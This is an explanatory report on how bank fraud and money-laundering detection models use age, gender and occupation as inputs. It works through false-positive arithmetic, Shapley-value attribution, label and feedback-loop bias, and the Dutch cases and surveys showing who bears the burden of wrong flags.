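# Age, Gender and Occupation as Predictors in Bank Fraud and Money-Laundering Models: Uses, Discrimination Risks and Remedies

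## How banks look for fraud and money laundering

Banks check new applicants, payments and existing accounts for signs of crime. They have traditionally used fixed rules to do this, and now increasingly use statistical models. A model takes what the bank knows about a customer or a payment and returns a score. A high score can lead to a refused application, a blocked payment or a report to the authorities. Besides information about the money, the inputs often include the person's age, occupation, and nationality or country of residence, and in some models gender.

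Fraud is taking money by deception. Money laundering comes after a crime and hides where the money came from. Rouhollahi (2021), in *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection*, divides laundering into placement (getting the proceeds into the financial system), layering (moving them through so many transactions that the trail is hard to follow) and integration (returning them to the criminals as investments or goods such as cars and jewellery).

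Banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. These require banks to verify who their customers are, monitor transactions, and report to the national financial intelligence agency when they have reasonable grounds to suspect crime (Goldbarsht, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System*). In the United States, banks file these confidential reports, called suspicious activity reports, with FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of them from banks and other filers, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Dutch banks' reports of unusual transactions more than doubled, from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to over 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks* (2026).

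### Four detection tasks

Banks first check for fraud when someone applies for an account. A model predicts whether the applicant is committing fraud, and the bank refuses the applications it flags. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of fraud at a large consumer bank. The fraudster applies online under a stolen or invented identity, then quickly uses up the account's credit line or receives illicit payments through the account. The bank bears the cost because it cannot trace the real person, but anyone whose identity the fraudster stole is also a victim.

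Payment fraud models predict whether a payment is fraudulent. The Dutch central bank, DNB, distinguishes payments that a criminal initiates without the account holder's consent, for instance after phishing, from payments that a criminal tricks the account holder into making, for instance through a romance scam or a forged invoice. In both cases the account holder is the victim, and the bank suspects the payment and whoever is behind it. A false alarm therefore delays a payment by the customer the check is meant to protect.

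Money mules are people whose accounts criminals use to move money, with or without the account holder's knowledge. A mule model predicts whether an existing customer or account is a mule. The suspect is the bank's own customer, and the victims are usually the people whose stolen money passes through the account. Each transfer looks ordinary on its own, so Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, score whole accounts by their counterparties, shared addresses and activity over time. Their Indian retail-banking dataset has 94,063 labelled accounts, of which 2.6% are confirmed mules.

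Transaction monitoring for money laundering, the broadest task, continuously screens customers' payments for signs of laundering or other crime. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) divides it into two parts. One assigns each client a general risk level, such as low, medium or high, which often determines how frequently the bank rechecks that client's details. The other flags suspicious behaviour at the level of a transaction, account or client, and predicts whether the bank should file a report. The suspect is again the customer. Laundering has no direct victim, as Jensen and Iosifidis point out, so it can go unnoticed for longer than card fraud, where someone notices that money is missing. The studies they review use inputs such as client age, nationality, residence and economic activity.

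### From customer record to report

A hypothetical customer, a 24-year-old shop assistant, opened her account eight months ago. Each month she receives her wages and spends them on rent and food. Then nine transfers arrive in one week from people who have never paid her before, and most of the money leaves for two foreign accounts within a day.

The bank already holds know-your-customer data on the shop assistant, including her age, occupation, nationality and how long she has been a customer. It also has her payment history, the devices and channels she uses, and any earlier reports about people she deals with. Engineers turn these records into features, the numbers and categories that a model can use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting mule accounts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that uses 280 features. Most are counts,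 sums and ratios of payments over the last 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Some compare the last week with a 180-day baseline, and these would jump for the shop assistant. Fifteen describe the account and its holder, including age, country of domicile and length of relationship, but the bank left out gender and ethnicity.

A rule-based system tests an account against a condition such as "more than N transactions to new payees within T days". A classifier instead learns from past cases how to combine features into a prediction. Jensen and Iosifidis write this prediction as a probability, F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), where x represents the features and y = 1 means that the bank should report the case. The system raises an alarm when F(x) ≥ ε, where ε is the threshold. *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper from the Dutch banks' association (NVB), says that such models raise fewer false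 alarms than rules and find complex behaviour that is hard to capture with rules.

The choice of threshold depends on how many cases staff can investigate as much as on statistics. The OCBC model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 because it gave the best balance between catching mules and avoiding false alarms on their test data. It also kept the queue short enough for the team to handle.

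Suppose the shop assistant scores 0.86. Her case becomes an alert, and an analyst opens it. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three possible outcomes: the analyst finds a harmless explanation, keeps the customer under watch, or escalates the alert into a case for deeper investigation. The analyst's material includes the customer's risk profile, industry, onboarding notes and earlier alerts, so occupation can influence the decision even if the bank left it out of the model.

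In the United States, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, describes what happens next (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act). The investigator documents a conclusion, and an individual or a committee with final authority decides whether to report. FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank must file within 30 days of detecting facts that may justify a report, or within 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. An automatic flag does not start this period, since an inheritance or a house sale can trigger one. The bank does not have to confirm that a crime took place. It must not tell the customer about the report, and federal law protects it from civil liability for filing.

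Countries differ in when banks must report a transaction. In Australia, according to Rouhollahi, software flags unusual transactions and a human reviewer decides whether they are suspicious enough to report. Dutch banks still report transactions at the "unusual" stage, but according to NVB they will switch to suspicious activity reports in July 2027 under new EU rules.

Few alerts lead to a report. In a survey of US banks, the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* counted about 16 million alerts and just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017, or one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Banks seem to drop most alerts before they become cases. A note by the law firm Sidley, *FinCEN looks to financial industry for comment on burden imposed* (2020), cites the institute's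 estimate that banks filed reports on 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases. If that estimate and the 2017 counts describe the same banks, only about one alert in ten became a case.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier needs past examples that someone has labelled as criminal or innocent. These labels are much more reliable for some tasks than for others.

Banks can label applications for new accounts by waiting to see how the accounts are used. *FairGBM* (2022) uses real data on more than 500,000 online applications to a large European bank, which labelled each one after a few months of activity, when it was apparent whether the account holder was a fraudster. If the bank refuses an applicant, it never learns whether the refusal was right. Jesus and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of financial data. For payments, the label comes from the payment provider. The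 national statistics in DNB's *More fraud in payments in 2025* are based on what providers identified as fraud, and customers who lose money have good reason to tell them.

The OCBC mule labels came from police orders to seize funds and from the bank's own analysts, who confirmed or cleared customers after review. This gave 1,680 mules and 496 cleared customers, a much higher share of mules than in the real population. To reach five non-mules for every mule in the training data, Zhang and colleagues added customers from the unlabelled population and treated them as innocent. They acknowledge that any undetected mules among these customers gave the model wrong labels to learn from.

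Money-laundering labels are the least reliable. A bank knows which customers its officers reported but, according to Jensen and Iosifidis, receives little information about what happened afterwards. A model trained on these decisions predicts what activity officers would find suspicious, which may or may not be laundering. Earlier alerts also determined which customers the officers reviewed.

### Why most alerts fall on innocent people

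Four quantities describe how well a model sorts customers:

- The base rate is the share of a group that is in fact fraudulent.
- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real fraud cases that the model flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent customers that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real fraud.

*FairGBM* gives realistic rates for account opening. About 1% of applications were fraudulent, and the bank would accept wrongly blocking at most 5% of legitimate applicants. Under that limit, an ordinary model tuned only to detect fraud caught about 67% of it. Those rates give the following counts for 100,000 customers.

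| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,620 | 94,380 | 100,000 |

The true positive rate is 670 / 1,000, or 67%, and the false positive rate is 4,950 / 99,000, or 5%. Precision is 670 / 5,620, which is about 12%. Out of every 100 people whom the model flags, 88 have done nothing wrong. The cause is the size of the two groups. There are 99 innocent customers for each fraudster, so a small slice of the innocent outnumbers a large slice of the guilty. (Plain accuracy is useless here, since a model that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time.)

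With b for the base rate, the general relation is

precision = (b × true positive rate) / (b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate).

For half of the flags to be correct at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.7%. A lower base rate reduces precision further. If only one customer in 1,000 were a criminal, the same model would flag 67 criminals and 4,995 innocent people, a precision of 1.3%.

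Most automatic money-laundering alerts appear to be false positives. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites an average of 95%, and Jensen and Iosifidis cite a figure of over 98%. Both figures are second-hand, and an analyst's dismissal of an alert doesn't prove the customer innocent, but the figures are consistent with the earlier arithmetic.

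The OCBC system looks like an exception. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, against 61% under the bank's earlier rules. It reaches that figure by flagging very few people. It raised eleven false alarms among 20,000 to 30,000 scored cases, a false positive rate of around 0.05%. Such a high threshold also misses mules, and their number is uncertain. The model's reported recall of 82% comes from cases that analysts had reviewed, so it leaves out mules whom nobody examined.

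### When the errors fall unevenly

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a quarter of the 99,000 innocent customers in the table are 50 or older, and the model flags 10% of them but only 3.3% of the younger ones. There are still 4,950 false alarms, an overall rate of 5%, but an innocent older customer is three times as likely to be flagged as an innocent younger one.

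Age and sex are protected attributes in many settings, meaning that the law restricts treating people differently because of them. A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one. For example, a customer whose occupation is listed as "retired" is probably older. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as by setting a lower threshold for customers over 60. It is close to what European law calls direct discrimination. Disparate impact, which is close to indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more without sufficient justification. The exact legal tests vary by country and banking service.

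Gaps like the one in the invented example above also occur in practice. *FairGBM* reports a clear relation between applicants' stated age and fraud in the real account-opening data. The model that detected the most fraud scored only about 33% on a measure where 100% means equal false positive rates for applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or more. Jesus and colleagues used a generative model to produce synthetic data from real applications, and *FiFAR* (2023) notes that models trained on these data also tend to produce more false positives for the older group. At OCBC, age had the largest average influence on the mule score of all 280 features, with older customers scoring higher.

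These banks all had reason to use age, because it helped predict fraud. But a model that raises its scores for a whole group will flag more of the group's innocent members as well as more of its guilty ones. Using an attribute such as age can therefore improve detection while making innocent people more likely to face a refusal or an investigation because of who they are. The hard part of building or judging such a model is deciding when the gain in detection justifies that burden, and how much of the burden can be avoided.

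## Why age, gender and occupation end up as strong predictors

An attribute such as age can help a model predict crime for different reasons. Young people may move stolen money more often than older people, criminals may prefer to target older people, or a bank may have checked one group more than another. A ranking of the model's features can look the same in each case, so anyone judging the model needs other evidence to find out why the attribute is predictive.

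### A Canadian model of high-risk customers

In *Anti-Money Laundering Machine Learning Pipelines*, Namdar, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that uses age, gender and occupation. It took second place in a University of Toronto student competition. The data, from the Canadian bank Scotiabank, cover 195,789 customers. They include each customer's name, gender (female, male or other), occupation (one of 250), age (18 to 92) and length of relationship with the bank. Separate tables list cash deposits and withdrawals, email transfers and wire transfers. About 2.8% of the customers are labelled high-risk, but Namdar and colleagues do not explain who assigned the label or on what grounds.

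It is also unclear whether these customers are real. The paper doesn't explain where the data came from, beyond saying that Scotiabank's data scientists "curated" them. The model comes from the 2023–24 edition of the competition. Contestants worked with real, encrypted Scotiabank data in 2020, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Results are in from the 2020 Big Data & AI Case Competition*, and with synthetic customer data in 2025, according to University of Toronto's *First place at U of T IMI Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*. U of T Magazine's *Every Crime Has a Footprint. The Challenge Is Finding It* also describes a later set as synthesized to resemble the bank's own. The organisers' announcement of the 2023–24 edition, University of Toronto Mississauga's *Fifth Annual 2023-2024 IMI BIGDataAIHUB Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Competition*, offered "real-world data",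 which could mean real or synthetic data. The results are therefore weak evidence about Scotiabank's actual customers.

Namdar and colleagues compared versions of the model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high-risk customer a higher score than a randomly chosen other customer. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They began with customer data alone, and a single decision tree reached only 0.592. Its accuracy was 95.8%, lower than the 97.2% they would have got by flagging nobody. On the same data, a random forest, which averages many trees, reached about 0.76 once the researchers had balanced the two classes. Boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, reached 0.870.

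The researchers then added payment features, such as the number, total and net balance of each type of transfer, and the AUC rose to 0.962. The model now put about 4 out of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, down from 13 with customer data alone.

In Namdar and colleagues' final model, the total number of wire transfers had the most influence, and age was the most influential customer attribute. Before modelling, they had charted the attributes against the high-risk label. They picked out the lowest age and tenure groups as promising predictors and saw that the share of high-risk customers differed between occupations. They drew no such conclusion about gender.

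Occupation's place in the ranking is hard to interpret because the model receives it in one-hot encoded form, with a separate yes/no column for each occupation ("is a teacher", "is a driver" and so on), so 250 occupations become 250 columns. Suppose that occupation moves each customer's score by 10 points, that all occupations are equally common, and that only the customer's own column contributes. Each column then averages 10 / 250 = 0.04 points across all customers. An age column that averages 2 points would rank far above every occupation column, although occupation as a whole matters five times as much. Namdar and colleagues mention this splitting. Adding up the occupation columns' contributions for each customer before ranking corrects the problem.

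Their reported performance also needs adjusting. The final model has an accuracy of 91.3%, a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 91.0%, which are consistent only if about half of the test customers were high-risk. Let b be that share. The model misses 9.0% of the high-risk customers, or 0.090b of all test customers. False alarms are 0.910b × 0.085 / 0.915, or about 0.0845b, so total errors are about 0.1745b. An accuracy of 91.3% means an error rate of 0.087, so b = 0.087 / 0.1745, or about 0.50.

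In a balanced test, the false positive rate is then about 8.5%. Among 100,000 customers with the data's true mix, 2,800 would be high-risk, and the model would flag about 2,550 of them along with about 8,200 of the other 97,200. Precision would be 2,550 / 10,750, or 24%, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. The AUC does not reflect this, because it compares one high-risk customer with one other customer, however rare high-risk customers are.

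### What a Shapley value measures

Namdar and colleagues ranked their features by Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributed to one customer's score. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players who produced it.

Take a model with two inputs, age and number of wire transfers. Its average score over all customers is 10 points out of 100. Among customers about whom one knows only that they are 24, the average is 20. If one knows only that they send many wires, it is 40, and if one knows both, it is 70. How much age adds depends on whether it comes first or second:

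| Order | Age adds | Wires add |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Wires first | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 40 |

With v for the expected score given what one knows, the general expression for two features is

Shapley value of age = ½ [v(age) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(age, wires) − v(wires)].

The two values add up to 60, the difference between this customer's score of 70 and the average of 10. Age alone adds 10 points. Being young and sending many wires together raises the score by 20 points more than the sum of the separate effects, and the method splits those 20 points evenly, so age gets another 10.

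With hundreds of features, there are too many orders to go through one by one, so Zhang and colleagues used TreeSHAP, an algorithm that exploits the structure of decision trees to compute the values quickly. Its results are in log-odds, a scale on which contributions add up. A feature's rank depends on the average size of its contribution over many customers, ignoring the sign. For age in their mule model, the average was 1.31. A contribution of that size multiplies or divides the odds of being a mule by about 3.7.

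Such a ranking describes how the model used the data it had. It can't show that being old or young makes anyone launder money, since a model will use any column that correlates with the label. It also can't show that the model needs the column. Suppose a dataset contains date of birth twice, under two names, and the trees happen to use only the first. That column may rank at the top, yet deleting it wouldn't hurt the model's performance, because the retrained model would use the copy. Real data rarely contain exact copies, but tenure, income, product type and spending habits together may come close to replacing age. Testing this requires retraining the model without age and comparing the results, which Namdar and colleagues don't report doing.

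Overlapping features also distort comparisons, as occupation did in the Canadian model. The mule model includes the same payment ratios for several periods, so their influence is split across several columns, while age's is concentrated in one. Age and two features about account openings ranked in the top three and accounted for 19.5% of the total influence. The next twelve features, all about transactions, accounted for 26.5%. Age was the most influential single column, but payment behaviour as a whole had more influence.

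Zhang and colleagues averaged across 400 customers from four weeks, a small fraction of those the model scores. If those 400 were unusual in age, a ranking based on all customers could be different.

### Rankings from other banks and from invented customers

Few banks publish such rankings. Besides the mule model, the clearest example from a real bank is in *TimeSHAP* (2020), which adapts Shapley values to models that read a customer's events in sequence. The researchers applied the method to a model that detects account takeover, in which a criminal gets control of someone else's account. The client's age had notably high Shapley values, which led the researchers to suspect discrimination. A later check confirmed that the model had higher false positive rates for older clients.

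Other models use personal attributes, but there is less information for comparing how well those attributes predict. *DELATOR* (2022) describes a money-laundering model at Inter, a Brazilian digital bank, with clients' income and address among its inputs. Jensen and Iosifidis review a model from an unnamed bank that combines demographic data with transaction statistics, and whose performance varied significantly between three countries. *Detection of money laundering groups using supervised learning in networks* (2016) uses data from AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that receives banks' reports. Its model scores networks of people and uses their mean age as an input, but the paper doesn't rank the inputs. Comparable rankings of gender or occupation from real banks are hard to find, so the case that these two attributes predict strongly is much weaker than the case for age.

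Synthetic data do not fill the gap. Kute, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning model for predicting money laundering transactions*, created Australian bank customers with a gender, age and profession, using national statistics to keep the mix realistic. They then devised the laundering scenarios and added suspicious transactions by hand. Shapley values computed on such data can at best recover the patterns the designers put in. The customers are also all between 25 and 60, so the data leave out the youngest adults, who appear most often in records of money mules.

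### Young mules, older victims and stolen identities

In British records, most suspected money mule cases involve young people. LBC's *Fifth of suspected money mule cases involve under-21s* (2023), using figures from the fraud-prevention body Cifas and the trade association UK Finance, reports that people up to the age of 30 accounted for 64% of suspected cases in the first half of 2023. Credit Connect's *Young adults account for 64% of cases indicating money mule activity* (2023) puts this at 11,015 of 17,286 cases, including 3,881 involving people aged 21 or younger.

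Adults under 30 also make up a much larger share of money-laundering arrests in England and Wales than of the adult population. Researchers in Cardiff and Bristol obtained records from 36 police forces for January 2020 to January 2025. Cardiff University's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30* (2026) reports that 8,956 of the 14,493 arrests, or 62%, were of adults under 30. Police officers told the researchers that students, especially international students, are easy to recruit. The study's leader, Nicholas Ryder, attributes this to financial hardship, manipulation and limited awareness. The researchers could not determine how many of the people arrested were students.

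So youth probably carries some real information about mule activity in Britain, but little about any one person. The eleven thousand cases in half a year came from an age band of millions of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

The age pattern also changes over time. Cifas counted a quarter more suspected cases among people aged 41 to 60 in 2019 than in 2018, and 6% fewer among under-21s. Police Professional's *Rise in the number of middle-aged money mules* suggests that one motive for approaching older recruits is that they may get credit more easily. Cifas warned in *Latest fraud statistics reveal middle-aged mules targeted by online money laundering gangs* (2021) that criminals were also seeking business owners with company accounts. But cases among people aged 30 or younger rose too, from 12,069 in the first half of 2020 to 21,322 in the first half of 2021, according to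 Cifas. A bank that trains its model on one year's cases may be using an outdated age pattern the next year.

In Singapore the pattern seems to be reversed, since the mule model there gives older customers higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment. Both patterns may be real, because recruiters choose their methods and targets locally. A bank can't use another country's statistics to estimate how age affects risk among its own customers.

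For payment fraud, age describes the likely victim. The brief for MindSumo's *Campus Analytics Challenge 2021*, a student modelling contest, called for a model to detect high-risk payments, especially for elderly and vulnerable adults whom scammers might target. It included no loss figures by age. If scammers prefer older people, a payment from an older person's account is more likely to be fraudulent, and a model will learn this even though the older people have done nothing wrong. The high attribution to age in *TimeSHAP* fits this explanation, since the account holder is the victim of a takeover, but older clients still got more of the false alarms.

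In applications for new accounts, the age on the form may be that of an identity theft victim. A 25-year-old fraudster, for example, may use the stolen identity of a 67-year-old woman. Age then predicts fraud because criminals favour the identities of people of certain ages. Police Professional reports that British identity fraud reached a record 189,108 cases in 2018, with young adults and the over-60s worst affected by the increase. Older identities may also be more useful to thieves if they give easier access to credit, which could help explain the age pattern in the real account-opening data that the synthetic Bank Account Fraud datasets imitate. An honest 67-year-old applicant then looks more suspicious because other people her age have had their identities stolen.

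### Official warnings, tenure and income

Occupation can become a predictor because an official body has named it as a risk. Rouhollahi describes lawyers and accountants who knowingly help criminals hide the source of their money. According to Cardiff University, the British government's 2025 national risk assessment called schools and universities an emerging vulnerability. A bank that reads such warnings may watch accountants or students more closely. Its staff will then report more of them, and in a model trained on those reports, occupation will help predict who gets reported.

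The label itself may already depend on the attribute. If the high-risk label in the Canadian data were a risk rating based partly on occupation, the model would partly be relearning the bank's own rules. High accuracy would then show that the model reproduces the rating well, not how many launderers the rating finds.

Age can also stand in for something that differs between age groups. Suppose that 2% of customers with accounts less than a year old are mules, against 0.2% of everyone else, whatever their age. Sixty per cent of the young customers have such new accounts, but only 10% of the older ones do. The mule rates are then:

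- young customers: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.2% = 1.28%
- older customers: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%

In this example, a young customer is no more likely to be a mule than an older one with an equally new account, but a model with age and no tenure would rate young customers as more than three times as risky. Giving the model the exact opening date would remove any reason to use age. Less precise tenure data would only partly remove it. Tenure in the Canadian data is a whole number from 0 to 49, presumably in years, so an account opened last week may look the same as one opened ten months ago. Age could then help the model estimate which is newer.

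If hardship makes students accept a recruiter's offer, a low or irregular income could explain part of what looks like an effect of age. A bank that records income, as Inter does, can check whether age still improves the model's predictions once income is included. Gender could also be predictive because it correlates with occupation, since many occupations employ mostly women or mostly men.

### How checks create labels

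Money-laundering labels mostly record suspicion, although the argument so far has assumed that they show who committed a crime. In *DELATOR*, a "suspicious" client is one whom Inter's own team reported to the authorities. The Australian network model uses a broader label. Its positive examples include networks built around people marked as suspicious in the database and networks built around anyone who had dealt with those people.

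If a bank checks one group more often, it will find more criminals in that group even when the groups are equally honest. Suppose a bank has 10,000 younger and 10,000 older customers. In each group, 100 customers (1%) are money mules, and new mules replace any that the bank removes. Staff can review 3,000 customers a year. They choose at random within each group and always recognise a mule. Because of an old rule about student accounts, they review twice as many younger customers as older ones in the first year. The bank then trains a model on the results and uses it to plan the second year.

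| | Younger reviewed | Older reviewed | Younger mules found | Older mules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Second year, reviews in proportion to estimated risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Second year, highest scores first | 3,000 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The error arises when the bank treats everyone without a confirmed label as innocent. The training data then contain 20 mules among 10,000 younger customers and 10 among 10,000 older ones, so the model estimates risks of 0.2% and 0.1%. Both estimates are far too low, and they make the younger group look twice as risky. If the bank divides its reviews in that proportion, the second year produces the same figures, which seem to confirm the estimates. If staff instead start with the highest scores, as they would with a ranked queue, all 3,000 reviews go to younger customers. The new data then contain no older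 mules, and all 100 of them go undetected.

In this example, the bank could spot the mistake by dividing the number of mules found in each group by the number of customers reviewed in that group. That gives 20 / 2,000 and 10 / 1,000, or 1% for both. The comparison works because staff chose customers at random within each group. In practice, banks use rules and earlier models to choose the customers who look most suspicious, so a group's rate also depends on how well those tools pick out mules in that group.

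Deployed systems have features that could create this loop. At OCBC, analysts' decisions go back into the watchlist and the labels for later training. The model's inputs also include the number of earlier police orders against a customer and the number of connected customers whom the bank has already reported. Past suspicion can therefore affect both the labels and the inputs. In the training data, the confirmed mules had all come to the attention of police or analysts, whereas most of the customers presumed innocent had not. If the people who came to their attention tended to be older for any reason, age would separate the two classes even if older customers were no more likely to be mules. This could explain why age is predictive, but so could criminals recruiting vulnerable older people, and the published results are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

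Undetected mules also count as innocent in Ahmad and Deodhar's Indian data, and testing does not reveal the mistake because the test labels come from the same investigations as the training labels. Ahmad and Deodhar removed information produced by investigations, such as freeze dates and alert reasons, so that the model could not predict the outcome from information that already reflected it. But removing this information could not change who had been investigated. Their proposed next step is to treat unlabelled accounts as unknown instead of innocent.

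Public statistics have a related weakness. The police data behind the British arrest figures show 570 offences of concealing or transferring criminal property in Greater Manchester and 404 for London's Metropolitan Police, although London has about three times as many people. Samantha Mapston, one of the researchers, calls enforcement "concentrated, uneven, and resource-driven". Some of the age pattern in arrests may reflect where police and banks look, and simple mule cases are easier to pursue than complex schemes run by older professionals. To separate differences in behaviour from differences in scrutiny, a bank would have to review a random sample of customers, regardless of their scores, and compare the age groups in that sample.

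## What a wrong flag does to a customer, and who has borne it

A wrongly flagged customer may face anything from a short delay to the loss of their bank account, depending on what the bank does next. Most of the documented cases come from the Netherlands, where complaints of discrimination in money-laundering checks led to a series of official inquiries. Few of these cases involve a statistical model, but a model's alerts can lead to the same refusals, account closures and reports.

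### From a delayed payment to a secret report

In September 2022 Jalal Et-Talabi, a customer of the Dutch bank ING, moved €100 from his credit card to his current account to cover a loan to his brother. ING flagged the transfer and began investigating it for possible terrorist financing, according to NL Times' *Customers sue ING Bank, allege racial profiling in anti-terror screening*. The bank also blocked payments by Anne Busser-Mohamed, whose husband has a foreign name. Dutch News' *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024) reports that the Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, ruled in favour of both customers. Its press release, *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024), adds that ING handled the discrimination complaint negligently.

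The law professor Van Praag (2024) explains in *Sanctiecontroles* how such delays arise. Banks compare names in payments with official sanctions lists. If a name matches, the bank holds the money until it has established, for instance from a date of birth, that the person in the payment is not the one on the list. Names like Piet Jansen aren't on the lists, so they don't trigger the check. Holding €100 is a nuisance, but a tenant whose rent payment is held can fall into arrears.

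A refused account does more damage. *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2022-0346* (2022), a ruling by the Dutch financial complaints institute Kifid, describes how Rabobank refused accounts to a woman and her children because of her ties to Panama, which counted as a high-risk country. She argued that the bank owed her a basic payment account and was discriminating by nationality. Kifid rejected her claim and accepted the bank's explanation that it could not meet the requirements of the anti-money-laundering law.

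People without a bank account have to use cash. For its full report, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), the Netherlands Court of Audit interviewed religious organisations and disguised what they said as fictional cases. In one, a migrant church with Venezuelan roots waits eighteen months for an account and pays for everything in cash. Refusing an account also undermines the purpose of the checks, because the bank can't monitor money that never passes through it.

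Freezing or closing an existing account cuts off someone who already depends on it. In another of the auditors' cases, a mosque's volunteer board misses the deadline for answering a letter about a transfer. The bank freezes the account for a month, and the board members pay the staff's wages out of their own pockets. A closure can also extend to other products. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025-0656* (2025), customers could not sufficiently explain cash deposits, and their bank announced that it would end the whole relationship, including the mortgage. Kifid sided with the bank, so this is not a proven error, but a mistaken closure could also include a customer's mortgage.

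The bank in that case also entered the customers in its internal referral register for eight years. A mistaken entry does more harm in a fraud database that several firms share, such as the one Cifas runs in Britain, because other banks can then turn the customer away too.

Customers can't correct a report to the authorities if they don't know about it. Most reports probably lead to nothing the customer would notice, but some lead to a police inquiry. OCBC's mule model counts links to reported customers, so a mistaken report could also raise the scores of the customer's friends and relatives.

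The Dutch reports are a state secret, so the auditors made up examples modelled on real reports from 2023. In one, a woman receives €153 in fourteen small transfers and says that relatives are contributing to an operation for a sister in Iraq. She can't document this and stops answering questions, so the bank reports her and ends the relationship. In another, the bank suspects that a customer is a victim of sexual exploitation, reports her transactions and closes her account.

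### When the model misses fraud

A model can also harm a group by flagging too few of its payments. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments from younger customers and 100,000 from older ones, and 200 payments in each group are scams. The model catches 50% of the scams against younger customers and wrongly flags 0.5% of their honest payments. For older customers, it catches 80% of the scams and wrongly flags 2% of honest payments.

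| | Younger customers | Older customers |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments stopped | 100 | 160 |
| Scam payments missed | 100 | 40 |
| Honest payments delayed | 499 | 1,996 |

Older customers face four times as many needless delays as younger customers, while younger customers lose money to two and a half times as many scams. Someone who compared only the false alarms would conclude that the model treats older people worse and overlook that it protects younger people less.

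In this example, the checks that delay older customers also protect their savings. An innocent customer whom a mule model flags gets no such benefit, because the victims are mostly other people. Suspicion of older applicants at account opening protects older people from identity theft, but not the honest applicant whom the bank refuses.

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because a bank has no labels for the mules and launderers it fails to detect. It therefore can't tell from its own records which groups it is overlooking.

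### Foreign names, mosques and migrant churches

Evidence about who bears the burden of wrong flags covers nationality, religion and ethnicity much better than age or gender. The Algemene Rekenkamer examined 217 reports that eight Dutch banks had filed on suspicion of money laundering, and 61.8% concerned someone with a foreign-sounding name. Many of these names were Middle Eastern or Eastern European. The auditors considered the percentage out of proportion to the number of people in the Netherlands with a migration background.

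If a quarter of all customers had foreign-sounding names, such a figure would mean that the banks reported them nearly five times as often per head as everyone else. Calculating a false positive rate would also require knowing how many of the reported people were innocent. The auditors note that part of the gap could have other causes, such as labour exploitation involving migrant workers, or transactions with countries on risk lists. They found no explanation for the whole gap, and they did no research inside the banks. They called the pattern an indication of discrimination, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

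In the interviews, umbrella organisations reported that Catholic and Protestant churches had also faced severe measures, but mostly in the past, and now mainly get questions when their boards change. Mosques, however, still get frequent questions about payments, including repeated ones about collections around Ramadan, and migrant churches struggle to open accounts at all. Too few individual congregations answered the questionnaire to establish how common these problems are.

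Surveys can only estimate how often customers believe they have been discriminated against. *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen* (Hollander and Van Werkhooven, 2025) surveyed a weighted sample of Dutch adults for the finance ministry. Of the 2,524 who had dealt with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years, 4.9% said they had experienced discrimination and another 2.5% were unsure. Together these groups made up 16% of respondents with a non-European migration background and 5% of those with no migration background.

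The survey followed a KPMG (2024) study that the ministry commissioned after complaints, particularly from Muslims. The ministry said then that one in three customers with a non-Western background experienced discrimination. Hollander and Van Werkhooven's new weighting lowers that to about one in four, again including people who were unsure.

### Age, gender and occupation

The 2025 survey also appears to provide strong evidence about age. Among the 201 people who reported discrimination or were unsure, 45% said age had played a part, 39% named migration background or nationality, and 26% named gender. In a regression, which estimates the link with each characteristic while holding the others constant, younger people were significantly more likely to report discrimination, but gender made no significant difference.

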